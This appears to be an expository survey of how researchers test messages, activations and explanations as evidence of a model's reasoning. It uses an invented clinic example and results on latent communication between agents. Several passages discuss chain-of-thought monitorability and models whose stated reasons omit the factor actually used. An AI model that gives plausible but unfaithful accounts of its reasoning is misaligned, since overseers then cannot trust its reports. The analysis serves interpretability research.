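# Messages, Activations and Explanations as Evidence of How a Model Reasons

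## Messages, activations and explanations, and what each can show

A neural network reaches its outputs through arithmetic that no programmer wrote step by step, so a correct answer shows little about how the network reached it. To learn more, researchers can examine the messages that AI systems pass to one another when they share a task, the activations inside a single network, or the explanations that a language model writes in ordinary language. An explanation can be a chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before its answer, or an account it gives afterwards when someone asks for its reasons. Different processes produce these kinds of evidence, and a test that suits one can mislead badly on another, even though all of them can look like a record of reasoning.

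In an invented example, a clinic asks a language model to choose between medicine A and medicine B for a patient. The clinic writes in the prompt that the kidneys clear medicine A from the body, that this patient's kidneys work poorly, and that the senior doctor on the ward prefers B. Poor kidney function is a sound medical reason to choose B. The doctor's preference also favors B but isn't a medical reason. The model answers B, and the clinic wants to know why.

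### One question inside a language model

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes what happens next in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from other token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron combines and enriches the information at each position. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software samples the next token from those probabilities.

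Blocks add to the vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: every layer takes its input from the stream by a linear projection and adds its result back in. At position *p*, after block *ℓ*, the stream is

$$h_p^{(\ell)} = e_p + u_p^{(1)} + u_p^{(2)} + \dots + u_p^{(\ell)}$$

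where *e* is the token's embedding and each *u* is what one block added. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and position while processing an input, and the residual stream supplies one for every layer and position. A prompt of 60 tokens in a model of 32 blocks yields 1,920 such vectors. At 4,096 numbers each, that makes nearly eight million numbers behind the choice of one medicine, before counting the intermediate results inside each block.

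Attention moves information between positions. At every position, each attention head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current query with the keys of earlier positions, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted values to the current position's stream. When the model has to name a medicine, one head might bring in information about the kidney problem and another about the doctor's preference. For Llama 3 70B, an open model much smaller than the largest systems, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links into the prediction at token 101 (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers.

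The software stores keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the cache holds only quantities derived from the residual stream, so an investigator does not have to search it separately. At each layer, a value is the normalised residual vector multiplied by a fixed matrix, and a key is the same vector multiplied by another fixed matrix and then rotated according to the token's position. In layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, rebuilding a key also requires the token's place in the window. The same derivation shows that the next-token probabilities depend on the residual vectors at all positions of a layer. The vector at the final position may therefore lack a fact, such as the kidney problem, that a later attention layer will retrieve from an earlier position.

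Many models write before they answer. Suppose this one writes "Poor kidney function means medicine A would build up, so B is safer" and then gives B. The model produces the sentence one token at a time, and each sampled token is fed back into the first block as a new embedding. This is the only way for information to get from later blocks back to earlier ones. What block 30 computes at one position can reach block 31 and above at later positions, but it can reach block 5 only through a written token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, therefore describe the chain of thought as working memory and argue that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through it.

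Choosing between two medicines takes few steps, so a model might do it in a single pass. The written sentence would then reflect a tendency to reason out loud rather than a need to. Korbak and colleagues consider the text an incomplete record even on hard problems. It can be incomplete because, while the model writes about kidneys, attention can still carry the senior doctor's preference directly from the prompt to the position of the answer, without that preference appearing in the written reasoning.

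Now a nurse asks the model why it chose B. The reply is an after-the-fact explanation, meaning an account of an answer the model has already produced. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes it as a new forward pass conditioned on that answer, with no guarantee that it draws on the internal state that led to the answer. It might, since the keys and values for the original prompt remain available. The model could equally well construct a fitting reason from the letter B and general medical knowledge. Researchers use the term "confabulation" for a fluent statement about a model's input or internal state that isn't supported by the evidence it supposedly reports.

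### A game between two agents

A message is whatever one agent passes to another, whether symbols, text or vectors. Research on how messages acquire meaning goes back to a signaling game by the philosopher David Lewis, in which a speaker describes an object and a listener has to pick it out from several options (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024, *Emergent Language*).

In a clinical version, a sender network receives a patient's record, which shows either poor or normal kidney function. A receiver network, which never gets the record, must choose between medicine A, which is right for normal function, and medicine B, which is right for poor function. The sender can transmit one of two symbols, x or y, and both networks earn a reward of 1 if the prescription is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning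 Era*, stress that the symbols in such games have no meaning at the start. The symbols acquire meaning as the networks play and training adjusts the networks' weights. A path between agents that works this way is called a learned channel.

The sender has four possible fixed rules: always x, always y, x for poor kidneys and y for normal, or the reverse. The receiver also has four, which makes 16 pairs of rules. If half the patients have poor kidneys, two pairs earn the reward on every patient, two never earn it, and twelve earn it half the time. In one of the perfect pairs x goes with poor kidneys, and in the other y does. Both score the same, so nobody can know in advance what x will mean. Even perfect play doesn't show whether x is a report ("poor kidneys") or an instruction ("give B"), because in this game the two always coincide.

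In four of the twelve half-successful pairs, the sender's symbol depends on the state of the patient's kidneys, but the receiver prescribes the same medicine regardless. In another four, the receiver's prescription depends on the symbol, but the sender always sends the same one. Researchers therefore distinguish positive signaling, where a sender's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where the receiver's behaviour changes when the message changes.

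A sender can also transmit a continuous vector. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that such a vector is equivalent to one more activation layer in a single larger network, because training signals can flow back through it from receiver to sender. When agents exchange discrete symbols and learn only from reward, each has to treat the other as part of its environment.

Agents built on language models usually exchange text, whose words already have established meanings. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys an alternative called latent messages, which consist of a model's internal vectors. The sender passes on embeddings, hidden states (the outputs of whole blocks) or a key-value cache, and the receiver feeds them directly into its own computation. Latent messages are appealing partly because they can hold more information. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or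 about 16.6 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 65,536 bits, though the receiver may use only a fraction of them. The drawback is that people need extra tools to interpret a vector, whereas they can read text immediately.

### How the kinds of evidence differ

One object can belong to more than one category. A hidden state that one agent passes to another is both an activation of the sender and a message to the receiver, and a chain of thought becomes a message when an agent forwards it. The comparison below therefore classifies each item by its role in producing an output. Explanations have two columns because a chain of thought comes before the answer and an after-the-fact explanation comes after it.

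| | Message on a learned channel | Activation | Chain of thought | After-the-fact explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what reads it | The receiving agent | Later layers, and later positions through attention | The model, at every later token; often people and automated monitors too | The person who asked |
| What training rewards | Success at the shared task | The output; activations change only as a means to it | With outcome-based training, the final answer | The text itself, as one more output |
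| Place in the causal path | Between the sender's computation and the receiver's action | Between input and output, inside the network | Between question and answer, beside the direct route through attention | After the answer |
| Meaning fixed in advance | No | No | Mostly, by ordinary language | Mostly, by ordinary language |

How much training pushes a chain of thought to look good depends heavily on what developers reward. Korbak and colleagues have in mind reasoning models, which developers reward for correct final answers regardless of the reasoning. Training shapes such a model's chain of thought, like its activations, only through its contribution to the answer, so the chain may contain things that training would penalize in the model's outputs. When a user prompts an ordinary model to reason step by step, the resulting chain is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless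 as everything else the model writes. Outcome-based training only partly protects the reasoning from this pressure. The same weights often produce both the reasoning and the final text, so rewarding attractive answers can also alter the reasoning, and some developers grade the reasoning directly.

The place of a piece of text or an activation in the causal path limits which tests make sense. A researcher can edit the sentence about medicine A building up and observe whether the model still answers B. Editing the reply to the nurse is not a comparable test, because the model had already answered when it wrote the reply. The reply may still be accurate, as a person's later account of a decision may be, but only if it is connected to the earlier computation, and that connection needs its own evidence. The model cannot answer without activations, but any particular piece of information in them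 may have had no effect on its choice.

Words with familiar meanings make a model's text easier to read, but they can also lead readers to take it at face value. A reader is more likely to do this with the sentence "B is safer" than with the symbol x. Understanding the sentence does not establish what role its words played in the model. Korbak and colleagues think a model could conceivably use tokens with quite different meanings, but they observe that training on human text currently gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do.

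### Four claims that are easy to run together

Suppose a researcher finds that activations in the middle layers differ reliably between patients with poor and normal kidneys. It is a short step to concluding that the model took kidney function into account, chose B on medical grounds, and gave the nurse its real reasons. That conclusion packs together four claims:

- Information about kidney function is present in the system.
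- The system uses that information.
- A given process, such as checking how the body clears each medicine, produced the answer.
- The system reports that process correctly.

Activations can show directly whether information is present in a model. A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from activations, and measure how well it recovers the state of the kidneys. For a learned channel, evidence of positive signaling shows that information is present in what the sender transmits. Presence alone shows little, however, because the kidney problem is written in the prompt and it would be surprising if no layer carried it.

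Showing that a model uses information requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes a message, an activation or a piece of text and measures the effect on the output. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that a network merely represents from information that its later computation uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) argues that a part of a network can hold easily readable information without affecting the output, or can affect the output even though a probe recovers little information from it.

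Some philosophers make use part of the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from Harding (2023), under which activations represent a property for a given task only if the system uses the information they carry about it to perform that task. The paper objects that this ties representation too closely to single tasks, because saying that a system represents kidney function is meant to help explain its behaviour across many tasks. On either view, researchers still need to run the intervention before claiming that the system uses the information.

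Interventions can also mislead. Eftekharizadeh sums up the inferences that fail as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". An analysis may attribute much of the answer to a component that the model needs for any fluent text. Pasting a foreign vector into the network may change the answer from B to A regardless of what the vector represents. To show that the model uses kidney function, the researcher has to establish that the effect depends on the vector's information about kidney function and is larger than the effect of a comparable vector without that information.

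The opposite mistake is to overlook information that the model uses. Say the model follows the rule "choose B if the kidneys are poor or the senior doctor prefers B; otherwise choose A", and both conditions hold. Changing either one alone leaves the answer at B, because the other is enough. The answer changes to A only when both change. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, proposes a test for written reasoning in which an assertion is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. Applied to one reason at a time, a test of that form would classify both reasons as irrelevant, even though the model's rule depends on them.

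Evidence that a model uses a piece of information does not establish how the model uses it. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role, because the same effect of an intervention may fit several accounts of what a component does. Suppose that, in a prompt without the doctor's preference, altering the kidney information changes the answer from B to A. The model may be checking which medicine the kidneys clear, or it may have a cruder habit of choosing the medicine named last whenever a prompt mentions a diseased organ. If the researcher then rewrites the prompt so that the kidneys clear B, but keeps the order of the names, a model that checks clearance should choose A, while a model with the cruder habit should still choose B. Evidence about the process therefore comes from a set of interventions for which rival accounts predict different results. Researchers can intervene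 on messages, activations and the chain of thought.

To test whether a model reports its reasoning correctly, a researcher needs both its explanation and independent evidence about the process, because the explanation cannot verify itself. Omissions are particularly hard to interpret. If the reply to the nurse never mentions the senior doctor, the model may not have used the doctor's preference, or it may have used the preference without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh points out that these two cases look identical from outside.

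The claims support one another in one direction. Information that a system uses must be present somewhere, even if a probe misses it, and a report can be correct only if there is a process for it to match. Most mistakes come from inferring the other way, by concluding that information is used because it is present, or that a process occurred because the report of it is sensible.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

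In language processing, the standard terms for this problem come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the output, and plausible if a human reader finds it convincing. The terms are older than the paper, which traces "faithful" in this sense to 1985, but Jacovi and Goldberg insisted that researchers evaluate the two properties separately. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that plausibility does not depend on whether the explanation is faithful or the model is right.

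Suppose the senior doctor's preference alone produced the answer. The explanation "Medicine A would build up in this patient" would then be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would be "The senior doctor prefers B", which most clinicians would consider a poor reason. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone acts on it. Their example is a judge who relies on a model's stated reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

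Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out several ways of checking whether an explanation is faithful. Human raters cannot judge faithfulness by reading, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Their ratings measure plausibility instead. Comparing explanations with correct answers rewards them for resembling what the model should have done rather than what it did. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations does not show that the explanations are faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided.

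Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if it is also procedurally sound, meaning that it meets the standards of good reasoning. By that definition, "the senior doctor prefers B" could be unfaithful even when it was the model's actual reason. Jacovi and Goldberg's narrower definition is better for diagnosis, because a clinic looking for bad reasoning needs a way to say that a model has reported its bad reasoning accurately.

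The distinction also applies to what one model writes about another. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations or answer questions about them. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such a description can be specific enough to pick out one internal state from all others and still be wrong about what that state does. For example, "Kidney patient, caution about dosing" might identify the right activation even if the model's choice of B had nothing to do with caution.

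Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg reason that every explanation simplifies the process it describes, so some input will always expose a mismatch, and every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or over a given range of inputs. For example, the explanation based on kidney clearance might be faithful for every patient whose prompt leaves out the senior doctor's opinion but unfaithful for many whose prompt includes it.

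## Testing whether a receiver uses a learned message

If two agents earn more reward after researchers add a learned channel between them, a natural conclusion is that the agents communicate. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on agents that learn from rewards and found that every paper surveyed relied on this kind of evidence. Each reported either the share of tasks the agents completed or the extra reward they earned with a channel.

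In the clinical game from the previous section, a better score would be good evidence that the receiver uses the message. The receiver never sees the patient's record, so it can beat guesswork only by reading the sender's symbol. In most systems, the agents see part of the problem themselves and take actions that affect the result, so one pair may outscore another simply because its members act better. Lowe and colleagues still accepted a rise in reward after adding a channel as sufficient evidence of communication, though too coarse to compare two systems. Later experiments on language models undermine the claim that such a rise is sufficient.

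Switching the channel off after training can make messages seem useful to a receiver when they aren't. Neural networks are sensitive to inputs unlike their training data, so a receiver that has always had a symbol in its message slot may fail when the slot holds zeros. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training each system from scratch with and without a channel. Equal scores don't rule out communication, because agents without a channel may do just as well by coordinating through a learned convention.

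### Measures of signaling and listening

To separate the sender's part from the receiver's, Lowe and colleagues defined positive signaling and positive listening. By their definition, a receiver listens if at least one message *m* changes its expected course of behaviour compared with a message of zeros:

$$\lVert \pi(o, \mathbf{0}) - \pi(o, m) \rVert_\tau > 0$$

Here π is the receiver's policy (its rule for choosing actions), *o* is its observation, and the distance compares the courses of action that follow. Almost any pair of agents with a channel will meet these definitions to some degree, so the practical question is how much signaling and listening occur.

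Three of the measures rest on mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another:

$$I(A;M) = \sum_{a,m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

Speaker consistency applies the formula to a sender's message and the sender's own next action. Instantaneous coordination applies it to the sender's message and the receiver's next action, with counts pooled over many games. Lowe and colleagues proposed a third measure, the causal influence of communication. To compute it, a researcher gives the receiver each possible message in turn within a single game and records the receiver's action probabilities. The researcher applies the formula within that game before averaging over games.

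Their survey also covers measures that do not use this formula.

| Measure | What it examines | Evidence of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency | Sender's message and its own next action | Signaling | Misses messages about observations or past actions |
| Context independence | Match between single symbols and features of the input, such as color | Signaling | Penalizes synonyms |
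| Message entropy | Spread of the sender's messages for a given input | Neither | A sender that always sends x gets a good score |
| Instantaneous coordination | Sender's message and receiver's next action, pooled over games | Listening | Misses responses that vary with the game |
| Causal influence of communication | Receiver's action probabilities under each message, within one game | Listening | The one-step version misses later effects |
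| Message input norm | Size of the receiver's weights on its message inputs | Absence of listening, if zero | Weights above zero prove nothing |

### A worked example in bits

Give the sender in the clinical game an action of its own: after sending its symbol, it either orders a blood test or doesn't. It sends x for half the patients and y for the other half. It orders the test for 90% of patients after x and for 10% after y. The four combinations of symbol and action then have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, while each symbol and each action has a probability of 0.5 overall. With logarithms to base 2, speaker consistency is

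$$2(0.45)\log_2\frac{0.45}{0.25} + 2(0.05)\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.25} = 0.763 - 0.232 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

Someone who had not seen the symbol would have one bit of uncertainty about the blood test, so the symbol removes just over half of that uncertainty.

If the receiver instead ignores the symbol and prescribes medicine B to a random half of the patients, each combination of symbol and prescription has a probability of 0.25, the product of the separate probabilities. Every logarithm in the formula is then log 1, or zero, so instantaneous coordination and causal influence are both 0 bits. Speaker consistency remains at 0.53 bits, as it would even if the symbol never reached the receiver.

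Pooled data can also hide a receiver's use of a message. Suppose the receiver acts by reaching for the left or right shelf, and the two medicines swap shelves every other day. The receiver can see the current layout. After x it reaches for medicine B 90% of the time, and after y it reaches for medicine A 90% of the time. These are the counts for 200 patients, 100 under each layout.

| Layout | x, left shelf | x, right shelf | y, left shelf | y, right shelf |
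|---|---|---|---|---|
| B on the left | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| B on the right | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| Pooled | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the pooled row, symbol and shelf are unrelated, so instantaneous coordination is 0 bits. If a researcher instead holds the layout fixed, presents x and then y, and weights them equally, the result is 0.53 bits for each layout and for the average. Lowe and colleagues make the same point with an agent that always chooses its best response to a truthful announcement. When the payoffs vary at random, so does the best response to a given announcement, and the pooled measure is zero on average.

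In this example, sorting the records by layout would have been enough to recover the 0.53 bits. Intervening also guards against mistaking shared information for listening, which sorting by layout would not do. If the receiver could read the patient's record, it might prescribe B for every patient with poor kidneys and never look at the symbol. Symbol x and medicine B would still occur together, so instantaneous coordination would be positive. Lowe and colleagues list a positive value as sufficient evidence of listening, but it is not sufficient when agents share observations, as the agents in their own experiments do.

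Causal influence can also be misleading, because the published algorithm weights each message by the probability that the sender would send it in that game. If the sender is certain to send x, the formula gives zero, however strongly the receiver would have reacted to y. A low value can therefore mean that the sender was likely to send only one message.

### Signaling without listening

Lowe and colleagues tested these measures on matrix games, in which a table of payoffs gives each agent's reward for every combination of actions. The agents were two networks, and each received both payoff tables. One network, chosen at random, sent a symbol, the other replied with a symbol, and then both acted at the same time. Their interests partly overlapped and partly conflicted. The games had 2, 4 or 8 actions per agent, with 4, 6 or 10 symbols.

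No communication developed when the payoffs were the same in every round. The agents settled on a single action or, in games of pure conflict, cycled between actions. The researchers then drew new payoffs at random for every round, so that each agent would be less certain what the other would do. With this change, the messages predicted the sender's actions. In the smallest games, speaker consistency averaged 0.19 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.001 for random messages. In an example pair that the researchers inspected, one agent was clearly signaling its next move.

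Changing the message had almost no effect on the receivers. In the published results, causal influence has a floor equal to the natural logarithm of the number of symbols, and a value at the floor means that changing the message has no effect. The average was 1.408 in the smallest games (floor 1.386), 1.797 in the middle size (floor 1.792), and 2.303 in the largest (floor 2.303). It was within 2% of the floor in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

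To find out why the agents signaled at all, Lowe and colleagues retrained them under altered conditions and measured speaker consistency again, in nats.

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Receivers get random symbols in place of the real ones | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| The message output is never trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
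| A separate network produces the messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In the second condition, no message could reach its receiver, yet the agents signaled as much as before and earned about the same reward. This happened because each agent used the same hidden layers to choose its action and its message. To choose actions well, those layers had to separate situations that called for different actions. Any message output attached to them, even one with random weights, would then tend to send different symbols for different actions. When a separate network produced the messages, the effect nearly vanished, although 0.12 nats remained in the middle-sized games.

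The receivers also had little to gain from the messages. When the researchers trained small classifiers to predict an agent's action, leaving out its message barely reduced their accuracy, because the payoff tables already contained most of the information needed. Agents with a memory of the previous five rounds and a different learning method behaved the same way. Lowe and colleagues conjectured that this could happen wherever actions and messages share layers, but did not claim that it happens often. More broadly, they found that most measures then in use tested only the sender.

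### System gain and pairing gain

The same problem is harder to solve when language models exchange latent messages, because the channel itself can change how well the receiver works. In LatentMAS, several copies of one model work in sequence, and each receives the key-value cache of the copy before it. In Cache-to-Cache, a trained module called a fuser converts one model's cache and merges it into the cache of a different model. The fuser's learned weights might improve the receiver's answers by adjusting the receiver's internal state in a way that helps on any question, whatever the sender computed.

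Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, separate these possibilities with three measurements of the receiver's accuracy: with the message for the current question (*A*<sub>M</sub>), with a message that the sender produced for a different question (*A*<sub>D</sub>), and with no message (*A*<sub>R</sub>). They define

$$\text{system gain } G = A_M - A_R, \qquad \text{pairing gain } P = A_M - A_D$$

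System gain is the benefit of the whole arrangement. Pairing gain is the part of the receiver's accuracy that depends on getting the right message. Swapping messages between questions preserves their format, size and general statistics, so any difference in accuracy must come from the match between message and question.

Wu and colleagues tested Cache-to-Cache with a sender and a receiver of roughly half a billion parameters each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the receiver scored 39.08% alone and 54.52% with the matching message, a system gain of 15.44 points. It scored 54.10% with messages from other questions, so the pairing gain was 0.42 points. On two other benchmarks, the system gains were 12.29 and 13.40 points, and the pairing gains were −0.47 and 0.00. LatentMAS had a system gain of 4.86 points on ARC-Challenge and a pairing gain of 0.60, the largest pairing gain among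 the five combinations of system and benchmark.

If the sender's content hardly matters, a better sender should hardly help. Wu and colleagues also found this when they tested Cache-to-Cache with one receiver and senders of increasing size. From the smallest sender to the largest, the senders' own accuracy rose by 29.85 points, while the combined system's accuracy rose by 3.54 points.

Wu and colleagues were testing rivals to their own system, so their choices deserve scrutiny. The system and pairing gains above for Cache-to-Cache come from a fuser that its developers released. For six other pairs of models, including every pair in the test of sender size, Wu and colleagues trained the fusers themselves, following the developers' recipe. The released fuser improved the receiver on all five benchmarks they tried, but the fusers they trained made the receiver worse in 29 of 30 cases. Fusers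 that do harm are a poor test of how well Cache-to-Cache can carry content, so the small benefit from larger senders is weak evidence against it. The result for the released fuser doesn't have this problem, but it covers only one pair of small models.

In Draft-KV, a system built by Wu and colleagues, the sender drafts an answer and passes on the keys and values from the draft's positions, which the receiver reads through a small trained module. With a sender of 8 billion parameters and a receiver of half a billion, accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Redux was 37.45% without a message, 78.04% with the matching message and 36.40% with a message from another question. The system gain, measured against no message, was therefore 40.59 points, and the pairing gain, measured against the mismatched message, was 41.64. In a version with a smaller sender, taking the keys and values from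 the question's positions instead of the draft's reduced the pairing gain from 28.23 points to 0.09.

Much of the gain could come from the receiver picking up the sender's answer, since the sender scored 75.04% by itself and its draft contained the answer it chose. But the receiver did more than copy. On ARC-Challenge, it correctly answered 24.1% of the questions the sender got wrong and missed only 1.1% of those the sender got right. Determining whether the receiver used the sender's answer or its reasoning requires working out what the message means. Pairing gain alone cannot distinguish the two, because both are specific to the question and disappear when the messages are swapped.

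### When the receiver needs the message

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), who have no competing system, ran similar tests in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* They asked whether pairing gain depends on how much information the receiver needs from the sender. They gave the sender a list of four invented facts, each linking one meaningless seven-letter string to another. The receiver got only a multiple-choice question about the list, with four options, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

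Under these conditions, with LatentMAS and Qwen3-8B as both sender and receiver, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had read a list without the information needed to answer the question, accuracy was about 24%. When the receiver got the cache for another question, accuracy fell to about 11%, well below chance, because the receiver usually chose the option that the wrong list supported.

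On ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problem by itself, the effect almost disappeared. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K was 93.68% with either the right or the wrong cache. Because failing to see a difference does not prove there is none, Cheng and colleagues tested whether the pairing gain was reliably smaller than 2.8 points, the average gain over text that the LatentMAS paper had reported. They set this margin before looking at the results. The gain was reliably below it in all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, though the 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K showed a small but real advantage of 1.52 points. For a model from another family, they detected no advantage but could not establish that any gain was below the margin.

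The results also show why the choice of replacement matters. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the receiver's accuracy by 14.7 points, and replacing it with random numbers of the same average and spread lowered accuracy to zero. A real cache from a different question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the receiver needed a well-formed cache, but almost any would work. A researcher who had compared the real message only with zeros or noise would have found a large effect and could easily have mistaken it for communication.

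A channel may fail to deliver information even when the receiver needs it. Cheng and colleagues tested Cache-to-Cache on the invented facts, using a released fuser for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The receiver scored 23.0% with the right cache and 22.7% with the wrong one, although it answered nearly every question correctly when the facts were in its prompt as text. This result agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding and extends it to larger models and a task where content was essential. KVComm, which passes on the cache from selected layers only, did better than Cache-to-Cache but worse than text, with a pairing gain of about 9 points.

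*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, July 2026), a causal audit, also tested LatentMAS, and its results look less clear-cut. It split the system gain into the effect of a message from another question and the pairing gain, which it calls content-attributable gain. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the system gain was −1.00 points. A message from another question lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and having the right message instead raised it by 5.17. A researcher who looked only at the system gain would have concluded that the channel did nothing. On the harder competition problems of MATH-500, the same model gained 15.00 points, of which 8.33 came from receiving a message even from another question and 6.67 from having the right one.

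The samples were small. The MATH-500 test used 60 problems with one run each, so 15 points is a net gain of nine problems, and the 95% interval for the pairing gain ran from 0.42 to 12.50 points. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, Zhang and Emu measured a pairing gain of 5.17 points on 100 questions, while Cheng and colleagues measured 1.52 points on 500, with more runs and somewhat different settings. Both studies found a positive effect, and the larger study gives the better estimate of its size.

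Zhang and Emu had the receiver produce a message for itself with the same amount of computation, a comparison that the other studies lack in this form. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, the sender's message worked better than a message from another question, but no better than the receiver's own. The message's content was useful in that test, but the receiver didn't need a second agent to supply it. They also measured how far each message shifted the receiver's probabilities for its first word, and found that large shifts did not reliably lead to better answers.

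### Harm from a wrong message

Pairing gain has a weakness of its own. It compares the right message with a wrong one, so it grows if the right message helps and also if the wrong one misleads. The definitions of Wu and colleagues make the two parts explicit:

$$P = G + (A_R - A_D)$$

The term in brackets is the accuracy the receiver loses when it gets a wrong message instead of none. If this loss is large, a channel can have a large pairing gain but only a modest benefit.

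*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, October 2026) contains a clear case. It describes diffusion language models trained to exchange messages of four short vectors. These models write an answer by repeatedly revising a partly blank text, instead of adding one token after another. In one test, two agents answered science questions from the QASC collection, and each held one of the two facts needed to choose among eight options. The table compares the result with others, in percentages and percentage points. A negative figure in the last column means that a wrong message was better than none.

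| System and test | No message | Right message | Wrong message | System gain | Pairing gain | Harm from a wrong message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache, ARC-Challenge (Wu and colleagues) | 39.08 | 54.52 | 54.10 | 15.44 | 0.42 | −15.02 |
| Draft-KV, MMLU-Redux (Wu and colleagues) | 37.45 | 78.04 | 36.40 | 40.59 | 41.64 | 1.05 |
| Draft-KV, HotpotQA (Wu and colleagues) | 32.28 | 42.48 | 15.05 | 10.20 | 27.43 | 17.23 |
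| Diffusion models, QASC (Gazzaev and colleagues) | 72.6 | 80.8 | 46.8 | 8.2 | 34.0 | 25.8 |
| Diffusion models, invented facts (Gazzaev and colleagues) | 8.6 | 72.9 | 9.3 | 64.3 | 63.6 | −0.7 |

On QASC the right message added 8.2 points, and about three quarters of the pairing gain came from the damage done by wrong messages. The test design made this damage likely because the researchers had trained the messages to preserve the sender's answer option and took each replacement from a question with a different correct option. A replacement would therefore steer a receiver that relied on it toward a wrong choice.

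The damage is still good evidence that the receiver uses the message's content, as Gazzaev and colleagues argue, because a receiver that ignored the content would do no worse with a wrong message than with the right one. But it is poor evidence that the channel is worth having. The same study found that a single late exchange raised accuracy on QASC to 87.8%, higher than with the four exchanges in the table. The researchers report no test with wrong messages for that version, so its pairing gain is unknown.

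For Draft-KV, the harm depends on the task. When both models received the same question, the harm averaged 1.41 points and the system gain 24.24. Training partly explains the low harm, since its last stage penalizes the receiver when a wrong message makes the correct answer much less likely than no message would. When each model received a different half of the evidence, as in the HotpotQA row, the harm averaged 10.98 points and the system gain 2.51, so harm accounted for most of the pairing gain in those tests.

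A more exact test is to replace one fact in the message and predict the receiver's new answer. When Gazzaev and colleagues did this with invented facts, the smaller of their two models changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and chose the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9%. A predicted change is better evidence that the receiver uses the message than a fall in accuracy, because general confusion could lower accuracy but would rarely lead a receiver to one particular wrong answer.

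### When a message is also an activation

The caches and hidden states in these experiments are also activations of the sender, but swapping them tests only how the receiver uses them. In Draft-KV, for example, the sender finishes its draft before its keys and values reach the receiver, so replacing the receiver's copy cannot change the draft.

In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave one copy of a model a passage containing the answer to a question, and gave a second copy the same passage with the answer blanked out. The second copy answered 20% of the questions. When the researchers replaced its activations at the blank with those of the first copy, at layer 12 of 28, it answered 57%. When they put the first copy's activations in the wrong place, it answered 10%. These results show that the second copy could use the fact. The score didn't include the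 first copy's own answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the first copy would have used the same activations to answer.

Whether a receiver can use a message also depends on how the message enters it. Deng and colleagues found that, without any training, a receiver answered 55.5% of questions when they placed another copy's cache beside its own. But when they replaced keys in the receiver's own cache with the most similar keys from other texts, it answered none. A swap test may therefore find no effect because of how the message was delivered, and the sender's activations may still hold plenty of information that the receiver could use if it were delivered another way.

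Suppose the clinic's language model passes its cache to a second model, and the second model prescribes B. Swapping in another patient's cache changes the prescription to A, and further tests show that the information about the kidneys caused the change. The second model therefore used that information, but the first model may still have chosen B only because the senior doctor preferred it, even though its cache contained the information about the kidneys. To find out what the first model relied on, researchers have to intervene inside it while it produces its own answer.

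## Working out what a learned message means

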